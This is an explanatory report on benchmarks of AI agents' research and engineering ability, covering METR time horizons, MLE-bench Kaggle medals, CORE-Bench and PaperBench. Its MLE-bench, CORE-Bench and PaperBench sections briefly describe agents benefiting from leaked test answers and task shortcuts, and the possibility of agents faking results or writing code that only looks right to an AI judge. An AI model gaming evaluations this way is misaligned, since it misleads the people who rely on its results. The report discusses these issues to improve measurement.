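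The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if METR's experts all took twice as long as they should, every model's horizon would also be doubled, and the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and the public data can't rule this out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

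### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't support measurements above 16 hours. METR can accurately locate the point where a model's success curve crosses 50% only if it has plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, nearly all the tasks are shorter than that. The few failures on long tasks then determine the estimate, and a faulty task or an unlucky run can change it a lot.

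With the slope from the worked example, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% near the horizon corresponds to almost exactly one doubling of the horizon (ln 1.5 / 0.41). There are 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so ten percentage points is about three tasks. Three extra passes could therefore raise the horizon from 12 hours to 24. This is only a rough guide, because the actual fit uses all the tasks.

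The lengths of those tasks are also uncertain, because METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives both reasons for not taking Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon literally, although she works at METR and considers its tests among the hardest and best available.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. The whole interval for Claude Mythos Preview lies inside it. The comparison between the two models is somewhat more reliable than this overlap suggests, because METR's intervals account for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and both models attempted largely the same ones. The time horizon still can't establish whether Mythos Preview was a step above the trend. Anthropic's capability index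 provides separate evidence on that model.

### The update of November 2026

To address the shortage of long tasks, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. The researchers tested public models on abilities relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America reports that they added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

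Time horizons kept growing on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It is harder to measure how long people take on tasks of this length, because having three experts attempt one 40-hour task requires three working weeks of paid labour, and some attempts will fail.

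The models did less well on the open-ended tasks, where success depends on judgement and no program can check it. They designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the tests and said he wasn't surprised by the outcome.

These results limit what a week-long horizon implies for machine-learning research, where choosing a good experiment is more like designing a useful evaluation than fixing a program. However, they measure ability at only one date, so they don't show a trend. If none of the designs was useful in 2026, progress could have been slow, or it could have been rapid but not yet have reached the standard METR's staff apply.

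### Which curve fits

People who accept METR's data still disagree about the shape of its growth. Four readings are in circulation.

The simplest is a single exponential. METR found that it fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve for models released between 2019 and March 2025. Most of the fast growth in the table above came after that period.

A second reading is that the time horizon has followed two exponentials, doubling about every seven months at first and about every four months since some point in 2023 or 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought the horizon might jump sharply, perhaps to eight hours by that summer, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem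 and learns from those that succeed. He saw somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps.

The third reading is that the horizon grows faster than any exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. One argument for this kind of growth is that a person who can run a two-year project can usually run a four-year one, so beyond some length an agent may need no new skills to handle longer tasks. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, used a curve of this type.

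When GPT-5 had just scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in the discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the forecast curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 55 minutes, less than a quarter of the forecast. This counts against that curve, but one with doubling times that shorten more slowly could still fit.

Finally, growth could follow an S-curve and level off. METR rejects this reading because it has seen no slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so later flattening can't be ruled out, and an S-curve fitted to the present data, which show only the rise, can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

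Cotra's forecast of January 2026 allows a test of the trend curves on results that came after they were drawn. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. A year later, the horizon would have been about 16 hours if it had doubled every seven months, and 40 hours if it had doubled every four. Cotra expected 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The figure reported in November 2026 was about a working week, or close to 40 hours. The tasks had changed and the figure is approximate, but the gap between 16 and 40 hours is large enough that the old seven-month rate now looks untenable. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also no shorter than the 89 days METR had found for models since 2024, so there is little sign yet that growth is still accelerating.

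The time-horizon data therefore suggest that growth sped up once, to nearly twice its earlier rate, and then stayed roughly steady. It is unclear whether this acceleration extends to other kinds of tasks. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's tasks can also be checked this way. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, progress might slow again once companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning faster than the rest of their training.

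Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the whole dispute is ill-posed. To say that AI ability grows exponentially, Lewis argues, one needs a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same change in temperature, and no such scale exists. This objection holds against any claim about ability itself, but it has less force against a forecast of task length, which can be measured directly. One can check whether the length of task that agents complete doubles every four months without deciding how much more capable the agents became.

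### Horizons in ordinary work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questioned what the horizon predicts outside METR's tests. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For September 2026, he reconstructed an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from general benchmark scores. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

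Most of that ratio comes from the extrapolation. METR's own 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 70 minutes, about six times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Six is also inexact, because the models and dates differ, but it is a more plausible estimate of the gap. There is reason to expect some gap, because METR's tasks are tidy and it uses newcomers' times. METR also later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

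Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. For forecasting the automation of research, this is more serious than a constant gap, which would only delay each milestone by a fixed number of doublings. A widening gap would mean that METR's trend doesn't apply to OpenAI's internal horizon. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which kind of gap this is. METR did find similar exponential growth in other domains, though at very different levels, so the trend isn't unique to its software tasks.

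## MLE-bench: agents in Kaggle competitions

METR's time horizon mixes machine learning with other kinds of software work. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists entirely of machine-learning engineering.

### Kaggle and its medals

On Kaggle, a company or research group publishes a dataset, a prediction problem and a scoring formula. Teams train models on examples with known answers and submit predictions for examples whose answers Kaggle keeps hidden. While the competition runs, a public leaderboard ranks the teams on part of the hidden data. A private leaderboard, which Kaggle reveals after the deadline, ranks them on the rest and decides the result. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the private leaderboard as a safeguard against models that fit the public scores but do badly on new data.

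Medals depend on a team's rank and on how many teams entered:

| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100 to 249 | 250 to 999 | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10 plus 0.2% of teams | Top 10 plus 0.2% of teams |

OpenAI's researchers started with 5,673 completed competitions to build *MLE-bench*. They dropped those run by the community, which are less carefully vetted, then screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of these, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15, not counting training time. The first 22 form MLE-bench Lite, a cheaper version of the test.

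Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, OpenAI's researchers split the public training data again, usually holding back 10% as a new test set. An agent gets 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) per competition. It must train a model to make the predictions, and it may not look up other people's solutions. The grader awards medals based on where the agent's score would have ranked on the original private leaderboard. The main result is the share of attempts that earn any medal. A perfect result would require medals in 75 competitions, and only nine people have ever won medals in that many on Kaggle.

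### One competition from data to medal

In Denoising Dirty Documents, one of the Lite competitions, entrants clean up scanned pages of text. Kaggle supplied 144 training images and kept 72 for its test. MLE-bench holds back a fifth of the 144, so the agent trains on about 115 images and is graded on about 29.

The score is the root-mean-square error, which measures how far the cleaned pixels are from the correct ones. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a do-nothing entry has an error of 0.265 and a gold medal required 0.018, so a gold-medal entry removes 93% of the error. With 162 teams, the cut-offs were 10th place for gold, 32nd for silver and 64th for bronze.

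AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle competitions, has the language model write a complete program that trains a model and makes predictions. AIDE runs the program, scores it on examples held back from the training data, and prompts the language model to fix or improve it. It keeps all the versions in a tree, so it can return to an earlier one when a change doesn't help. The agent can use a server to check the format of its submission file, but not its score. When the time is up, AIDE submits the version it judges best.

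In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran AIDE on this competition for five hours with OpenAI's o4-mini. AIDE beat 57% of the teams, which would put it around 70th, just short of a bronze medal. Their own scaffold, CoMind, used the same model but could also read code and discussions that entrants had posted before the deadline. CoMind beat 98.8% of the teams, enough for about third place and a gold medal.

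### The medal rate from 2024 to 2026

In OpenAI's first tests, the best agent combined AIDE with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and won medals in 16.9% of attempts. Many failures came from elementary mistakes, such as overloading the machine's memory, losing track of time or submitting invalid files that the agents could have checked first.

OpenAI has since kept a public leaderboard. Here are some of the entries for all 75 competitions:

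| Date | Scaffold | Model | Medal rate | Declared use of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 16.9% | |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% | |
| July 2025 | Neo | Undisclosed | 34.2% | |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% | |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1% | |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | |
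| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | |
| February 2026 | LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.7% | Yes |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Four models | 77.8% | Yes |

In March 2026 Dalpha reported 79.1% in *Cobra Agent*, using two Gemini models. In November, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported 70.7% in *Pro² Agent*, which equalled the best 24-hour result in their comparison of published systems. With 48 hours, their agent reached 76.0%. They left out systems that used feedback from the test set, and their comparison doesn't include Dalpha's result.

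The best rate without declared leaks rose by about 20 percentage points in the eleven months to September 2025 and by another 25 in the following four. If Dalpha's result counts, the rate rose another 18 points by March 2026 and then stopped rising. If that result is excluded, the rate rose only nine points between January and November 2026. In both cases, much of the growth came in a few months around the end of 2025, which looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting acceleration.

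Progress on the leaderboard may have slowed because the remaining competitions are hard for agents. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes an agent that won medals in 70.2% of attempts. Counting the best of three attempts at each competition raised the figure only to 72.0%, or 54 of 75 competitions, so the agent won medals in nearly the same competitions each time. In 2024, by contrast, giving o1-preview eight attempts instead of one doubled its rate to 34.1%.

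Recent entries also don't use the best models. Chen and colleagues ran their agent on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their comparison includes no entry that uses Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, though both appear in their results on another benchmark. The slow growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the underlying models stopped improving at this work.

### Better models or better scaffolds?

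Developers often changed the model and the scaffold at the same time, but some pairs of results differ mainly in one of them:

| What stayed the same | What changed | Medal rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o to o1-preview | 8.7% to 16.9% | 8.2 |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview to GPT-5 | 22.4% to 35.1% | 12.7 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 59.6% to 64.4% | 4.8 |
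| GPT-4o | MLAB, a general-purpose scaffold, to AIDE | 0.8% to 8.7% | 7.9 |
| o1-preview | AIDE to R&D-Agent | 16.9% to 22.4% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | 43.6% to 59.6% | 16.0 |

Some of these pairs form a path from AIDE with o1-preview, at 16.9%, to Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro, at 64.4%. On this path, scaffold changes add 21.5 points and model changes add 17.5. The remaining 8.5 points come from the switch from R&D-Agent with GPT-5 to Famou-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed both. Scaffolds account for between 45% and 63% of the rise, depending on how one divides those 8.5 points.

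This estimate is rough, because a different path would give a different split and a good scaffold may need a good model to work at all. R&D-Agent had 12 hours with GPT-5 but 24 with o1-preview, so the table probably understates the gain from changing models. The balance seems to have shifted from models toward scaffolds. Models contributed more up to September 2025, but the largest single gain in the table came from a new scaffold on an unchanged model, during the burst at the end of the year.

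Controlled experiments confirm that scaffolds strongly affect results. Chen and colleagues compared a plain coding loop with their own scaffold, using the same models and tools. Their scaffold first identifies what makes a problem hard, then tests possible remedies one at a time. On MLE-bench Lite, the first complete solution from the plain loop won a medal 12.1% of the time, against 57.6% for their scaffold. After five solutions, the rates were 30.3% and 66.7%. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, a better way of searching through candidate programs raised the Lite medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%. *MLExpert* (2026) reports 47.0% for a small model in a scaffold built for machine learning and 36.4% for the same model in Claude Code, a general programming tool.

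Some scaffolds improve by reusing earlier work. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes an agent that won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions when it started with no experience, and in 77.3% after a long series of attempts in which it stored reusable skills. The second figure is comparable to a practised competitor's result, while most entries on the leaderboard start each competition without experience from earlier attempts.

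*AgentGA* (2026) compares agents on 16 competitions by the share of human entrants they beat on Kaggle's leaderboards. AIDE averaged 51.4% with GPT-4 Turbo and 57.6% with another model, while a new scaffold using that second model averaged 71.1%. With either model, AIDE did no better than AutoGluon, a conventional program that automatically tries standard methods without a language model and averaged 57.9%.

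A rising medal rate is thus a poor measure of improvement in the models alone. The gains from scaffolds are real, since anyone can use the model and scaffold together. But developers tuned many scaffolds for Kaggle-style problems, so the gains may not appear in other machine-learning work.

### Leaked answers and combined models

OpenAI marks a leaderboard entry when the agent's developers say that it used leaked test answers. LoongFlow and Disarray are both marked. An unmarked entry may still have benefited from a leak that the agent's developers didn't notice or report.

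OpenAI has found serious leaks in four competitions. In Random Acts of Pizza, for example, entrants predict whether an online request for a free pizza will succeed, but one field in the data names the person who gave the pizza. A model that uses this field can predict every outcome correctly.

Disarray's 77.8% corresponds to about 58 medals. If four of them came from the four leaky competitions, it still won medals in about 54 of the other 71, or 76.5%. These known leaks therefore explain little of its lead over agents near 61%, though Disarray may have used other leaks.

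Disarray also combines Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Two models that each succeed in 60% of competitions would together succeed in 84% (1 − 0.4²) if their failures were independent and the scaffold always picked the better submission. If they failed in the same competitions, combining them would add nothing. The leaderboard has no result for Disarray with a single model, so the gain from combining models is unknown.

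### How much a medal proves

Medals are easier to win on MLE-bench than on Kaggle, at least for the agents of 2025. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) tested six combinations of scaffold and model on 15 Lite competitions that still accept late entries. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 20% of the competitions on MLE-bench's rebuilt tests, but in 7% on the real leaderboards. Across all 90 attempts, agents won 18 medals on the rebuilt tests and nine on Kaggle. Only three attempts won a medal on both.

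Those counts show that the rebuilt tests can give quite different results, but they are too small to justify halving every score on MLE-bench. A random slice of the training data closely resembles the rest of it, whereas Kaggle's real test data may come from a different time or place. Some of the new test sets are also tiny, such as the three-sample set for a competition on segmenting kidney images.

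*Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) reports that an agent called Agent K, scored on Kaggle's own test data, achieved the equivalent of four gold and four silver medals in competitions that had awarded real medals.

Agents also have an advantage in older competitions because they can use methods that didn't exist when the human teams entered. Kulibaba and colleagues also tested agents on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, where people and agents had nearly the same tools. No agent won a medal. The best beat 14% of the human entrants, compared with about 48% in the older competitions. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, for six hours, so stronger agents might have done better.

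Old competitions also have published solutions, which models may have seen in training. When OpenAI's researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, GPT-4o's medal rate only fell from 8.5% to 8.4%. They also found no link between how familiar GPT-4o was with a competition and how well it did. This is good evidence that memorised solutions didn't inflate GPT-4o's score, but the researchers didn't claim the same for later models.

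Many agents had better hardware than Kaggle gives its users for free, which is a GPU with 16 GB of memory. MLE-bench's standard GPU has 24 GB, and some 2026 entries used two of NVIDIA's much faster H100s. Extra hardware made little difference to GPT-4o, which did about as well with no GPU. Newer agents benefit from more computing time. PiEvolve won medals in 52.0% of attempts with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24 hours. Human teams often had weeks or months to work on a competition.

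Medals are also a coarse measure of quality. *MLE-World* (2026) gives an example in which one agent won twice as many golds as another but had a worse average rank, partly because it failed more often to produce a valid submission. Chen and colleagues' agent won more medals overall in 48 hours than an earlier system, MARS+, but fewer golds (25.3% against 33.8%).

### Medical imaging

In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026) built a similar test from 20 medical-imaging competitions. They tested the scaffolds AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent with versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile of human competitors. On MLE-bench, the same scaffolds had won medals in 17% to 35% of attempts with models from 2024 and 2025.

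Medical scans are large, models take a long time to train on them, and the data needs specialised preparation. Kenia and colleagues attribute the failures to gaps in both medical knowledge and engineering skill. Success in typical Kaggle competitions evidently didn't carry over to medical imaging. The experiment didn't include the scaffolds that later passed 60% on MLE-bench, so it can't show whether the gap has since narrowed.

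### Live competitions

Competitions that are still running have no published winning solutions, and Kaggle grades the entries. In 2025 Li and colleagues entered CoMind, using o4-mini, in eight of them. It ranked ahead of 92.6% of human competitors on average, with results ranging from 4th of 1,966 teams to 22nd of 167. All eight positions met Kaggle's medal thresholds, two for gold, five for silver and one for bronze.

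CoMind won medals in only 36% of MLE-bench competitions. Part of the difference from its results in live competitions may be that the live rankings weren't final, and human teams could still improve. Entrants also share code during a live competition, which gives everyone a strong starting point. CoMind built on this shared code and improved on the best of it in five of the eight live competitions.

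People have also done well by directing agents, although such results can't show what the agents would have achieved alone. NVIDIA describes a competitor who guided language-model agents to first place in a March 2026 competition to predict which telecom customers would leave. The winning entry combined 150 models chosen from 850. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes finishing 93rd of more than 6,000 teams in a three-month competition on the geology of wells. Agents wrote essentially all of his code and ran most of the experiments, while he decided what to try next.

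## CORE-Bench and PaperBench: reproducing published research

An agent in a Kaggle competition may use any method that scores well. Reproducing a published result is stricter, because the paper specifies both the method and the number that method should produce.

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results by rerunning the authors' code on their data. This mostly involves installing old software, finding the right script and reading the output. In PaperBench, the agent must instead rebuild the experiment from the text of the paper and write all the code itself, which takes a human expert several days or more.

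### CORE-Bench: rerunning a paper's own code

For *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) chose 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code together with the software it needs. They kept only papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes and gave stable results, and checked that they could reproduce each one. They used half the papers to develop agents and half to test them. Only 18 of the 45 test papers are in computer science, so CORE-Bench measures how well agents handle research code in general.

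Each paper comes with questions about the output of its code, such as a neural network's accuracy at a certain point in training. An agent passes only if it answers all of a paper's questions correctly. The questions are the same at all three difficulty levels, but the agent gets less help at the higher levels. The scores are for the best agent of 2024, which used GPT-4o.

| Level | What the agent gets | Score |
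|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | 60.0% |
| Medium | The code, and a file that sets up the right software automatically | 57.8% |
| Hard | The code and the authors' README file | 21.5% |

Agents on the hard level often got stuck installing the same software library again and again. When Siegel and colleagues raised the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task, GPT-4o's success rate on the development papers rose only from 26% to 31%.

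The scaffold affected scores from the start. GPT-4o scored 6.7% on CORE-Bench's hard level with AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, and 21.5% with CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT that Siegel and colleagues adapted to the benchmark in a few days.

### From 42% to 95% in about a week

The best score on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, rose to 38% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and to 51% with Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 42% in November, but on 3 December the benchmark's team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the same model had scored 95%. Anthropic cites the rise from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months as evidence that AI progress is accelerating.

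The same model's score rose from 42% to 78% that week when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Anthropic's Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent.

Carlini also found grading errors. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range predicted from those runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and a harmless rounding difference counted as a mistake. Some questions also had more than one reasonable answer. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed another because its dataset was no longer online. This brought the score to 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks.

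The new scaffold therefore accounts for 36 of the 53 points gained that week, and the corrections for the other 18 (the figures are rounded). But Claude Code didn't help every model. These are the scores before the corrections:

| Model | Released | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44% | 62% |
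| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42% | 78% |

Before Opus 4.5, the record was 51%, set by Opus 4.1 with the CORE-Agent scaffold. Changing only the model to Opus 4.5 lowered the score to 42%, as did changing only the scaffold. Changing both raised it to 78%. This 27-point gain can't be divided between the model and the scaffold, because neither change produced a gain without the other. The nine-point drops may be noise, since each score comes from a single run and nine points is only four tasks. The 36-point gap between 42% and 78% is 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

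The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones.

In Claude Code alone, scores rose from 47% with Sonnet 4 to 78% with Opus 4.5 six months later. That growth is fast but spread over several models. The grading corrections would probably have raised the earlier scores too, though by less, because weaker agents seldom got far enough to run into the errors.

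### Testing older models again

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through the agents' logs and found many more faults in the hard level. Fifteen of the 45 tasks contained errors that made agents look worse than they were, and 20 had shortcuts that made them look better (four tasks had both). In one task, an agent could guess the label of a line in a plot from its colour, because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order.

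Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% on it, so shortcuts don't explain most of the 95% score. The researchers also wrote 19 tasks, mainly from physics, engineering and economics, and agents scored between 84% and 100% on them.

They tested several generations of OpenAI models on v1.1, all in the same version of Codex CLI, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code:

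| Model | Released | Score on v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 97.4% |

GPT-5's best score on the original leaderboard was 27%. Yet GPT-5, released more than three months before the benchmark was "solved", could evidently already do most of this work when given a good scaffold and fair questions. The score rises by only five tasks from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex, with no jump at the end of 2025.

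Opus 4.5 also did far better on the new version with the old scaffold, CORE-Agent, rising from 42% to 82%, only three tasks behind Claude Code. This is a bigger gain than the grading corrections gave in Claude Code, so the different tasks or more generous limits on the agent's work probably helped too. Opus 4.6 got every task right in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 scored just 51% with it, against 95% in Codex CLI.

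Based on the logs, the likely reason is that GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a plot in 56% of CORE-Agent runs but only 1% of Codex CLI runs, where it usually read the numbers from the program's output. Reading the picture worked well when the paper's code had run cleanly, but agents that did so after abandoning the code were right only about half the time.

Company scaffolds don't always have such a large advantage. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither tool gave Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's default scaffolds. The size of the gain on CORE-Bench seems to depend partly on CORE-Agent, the scaffold used for comparison.

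The December 2025 jump therefore came mostly from correcting the measurement. Agents improved greatly between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but nobody has published results for the models in between using the same good scaffold and corrected tasks, so the improvement could have been gradual or sudden.

### How much time agents save

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial. Five of them, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers. They worked 25 sessions with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and 25 without AI.

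Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long on average as sessions with AI. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did. In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The trial measured time and didn't check whether the answers were correct. The participants were also co-authors of the study, so they may have wanted the agent to do well.

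Most published research is harder to rerun than the papers in CORE-Bench, which come from CodeOcean. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CodeOcean favours projects that already work, while in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data.

### PaperBench: rebuilding a paper from its text

In April 2025 OpenAI released a much harder test, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), based on 20 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had chosen for a talk or special attention in 2024. The agent gets a paper, clarifications from its authors and a GPU. It must write all the code for the experiments and a script that runs them. It may browse the web but not look at the authors' code.

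When the agent finishes, the graders run its script on a fresh machine. This prevents an agent from typing the paper's numbers into a results file and claiming to have produced them.

Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to write its rubric, a tree of requirements that become more specific at each level. The requirements at the ends of the branches, called leaves, number 8,316 across all the rubrics, and each is graded pass or fail. A leaf can cover whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, or whether the result matched the paper. The agent never sees the rubric.

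Each requirement has a weight, and the score at each branching point is the weighted average of the scores below it. In this invented rubric, a paper has two contributions, a new training method with weight 2 and a comparison with an older method with weight 1:

| Contribution | Leaf | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | Code is correct | 1 | Pass |
| New method | Experiment runs | 1 | Pass |
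| New method | Result matches | 2 | Fail |
| Comparison | Code is correct | 1 | Pass |
| Comparison | Experiment runs | 1 | Fail |
| Comparison | Result matches | 2 | Fail |

The new method scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%. The comparison scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 25%. The whole replication scores (2 × 50% + 1 × 25%) / 3, or about 42%, even though the agent hasn't matched any results.

Starace and colleagues included this partial credit so that scores would rise incrementally as agents improved. A CORE-Bench score of 42% means that the agent got 42% of the papers entirely right, while a PaperBench score of 42% can include credit for papers it only partly reproduced.

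### The AI judge

A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model does the grading. It gets the paper, the rubric and the most relevant files from the agent's work, and grades one leaf at a time.

To check the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their grades with the judge's. With OpenAI's o3-mini as judge, 83% of the grades matched. The F1 score, which penalises both wrong passes and wrong fails, was also 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Grading one attempt with o3-mini cost about $66.

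The judge is wrong on about one leaf in six. With hundreds of leaves per paper, random errors largely cancel in the total. But a judge that was consistently too generous would inflate every score, and the risk is greater if agents learn to write code that only looks right.

### First results and the comparison with PhDs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. No other model reached 10%. Most models stopped long before the 12-hour limit, treating either the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable.

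Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold that kept the agent from stopping early and prompted it to work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the scaffold. On a version of the test that grades only the code, o1 scored 43.4%. Writing plausible code was evidently easier for it than making the experiments run and produce the right results.

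For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people tried to reproduce each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, these attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1.

As on RE-Bench, the agent started faster, but the people overtook it. o1 made most of its progress in the first hour, and the PhDs were ahead after 24 hours.

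The comparison sets the humans' best attempts against o1's average, which favours the humans. The participants could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so the 41.4% measures what a good machine-learning PhD could do with the AI help of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison covers only three papers.

### PaperBench scores at the end of 2025

OpenAI later ran its own models, without web browsing, on the ten of the 20 papers with less than 10 GB of external data. The blog post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* gives scores of 24% for GPT-5, 34% for GPT-5.1 and 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

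Scores rose by 16 points between August and November 2025 and then stayed level for a month. The series is too short to show whether this was a one-time jump or a change in the rate of growth. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2, which could hide some improvement in the newer model.

A score of 40% doesn't show that agents had caught up with the PhDs, who scored 41.4% on different papers and could use the web. Scores from different set-ups are also hard to compare, because changing the scaffold in the original experiment moved o1's score by 11 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by five.

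### Newer papers, and full success

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of reproduction on 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. It uses one central result from each paper and groups the papers by what their authors released. An agent has to get within a set tolerance of the published number, and a second model checks the logs to confirm that the agent's number came from a real experiment.

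| What the authors released | What the agent must do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the code | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model and test it | 27% |
| Data, but no code | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

The 41% is far below the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, although in both cases the agent has everything it needs. One reason is that Salunkhe and colleagues tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and three open-weight models, of which DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best, but none of the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They also ran every model in a very simple scaffold. The papers are also harder to reproduce, because many need much more computing than CORE-Bench's 45-minute limit allows and nobody had packaged the software in advance.

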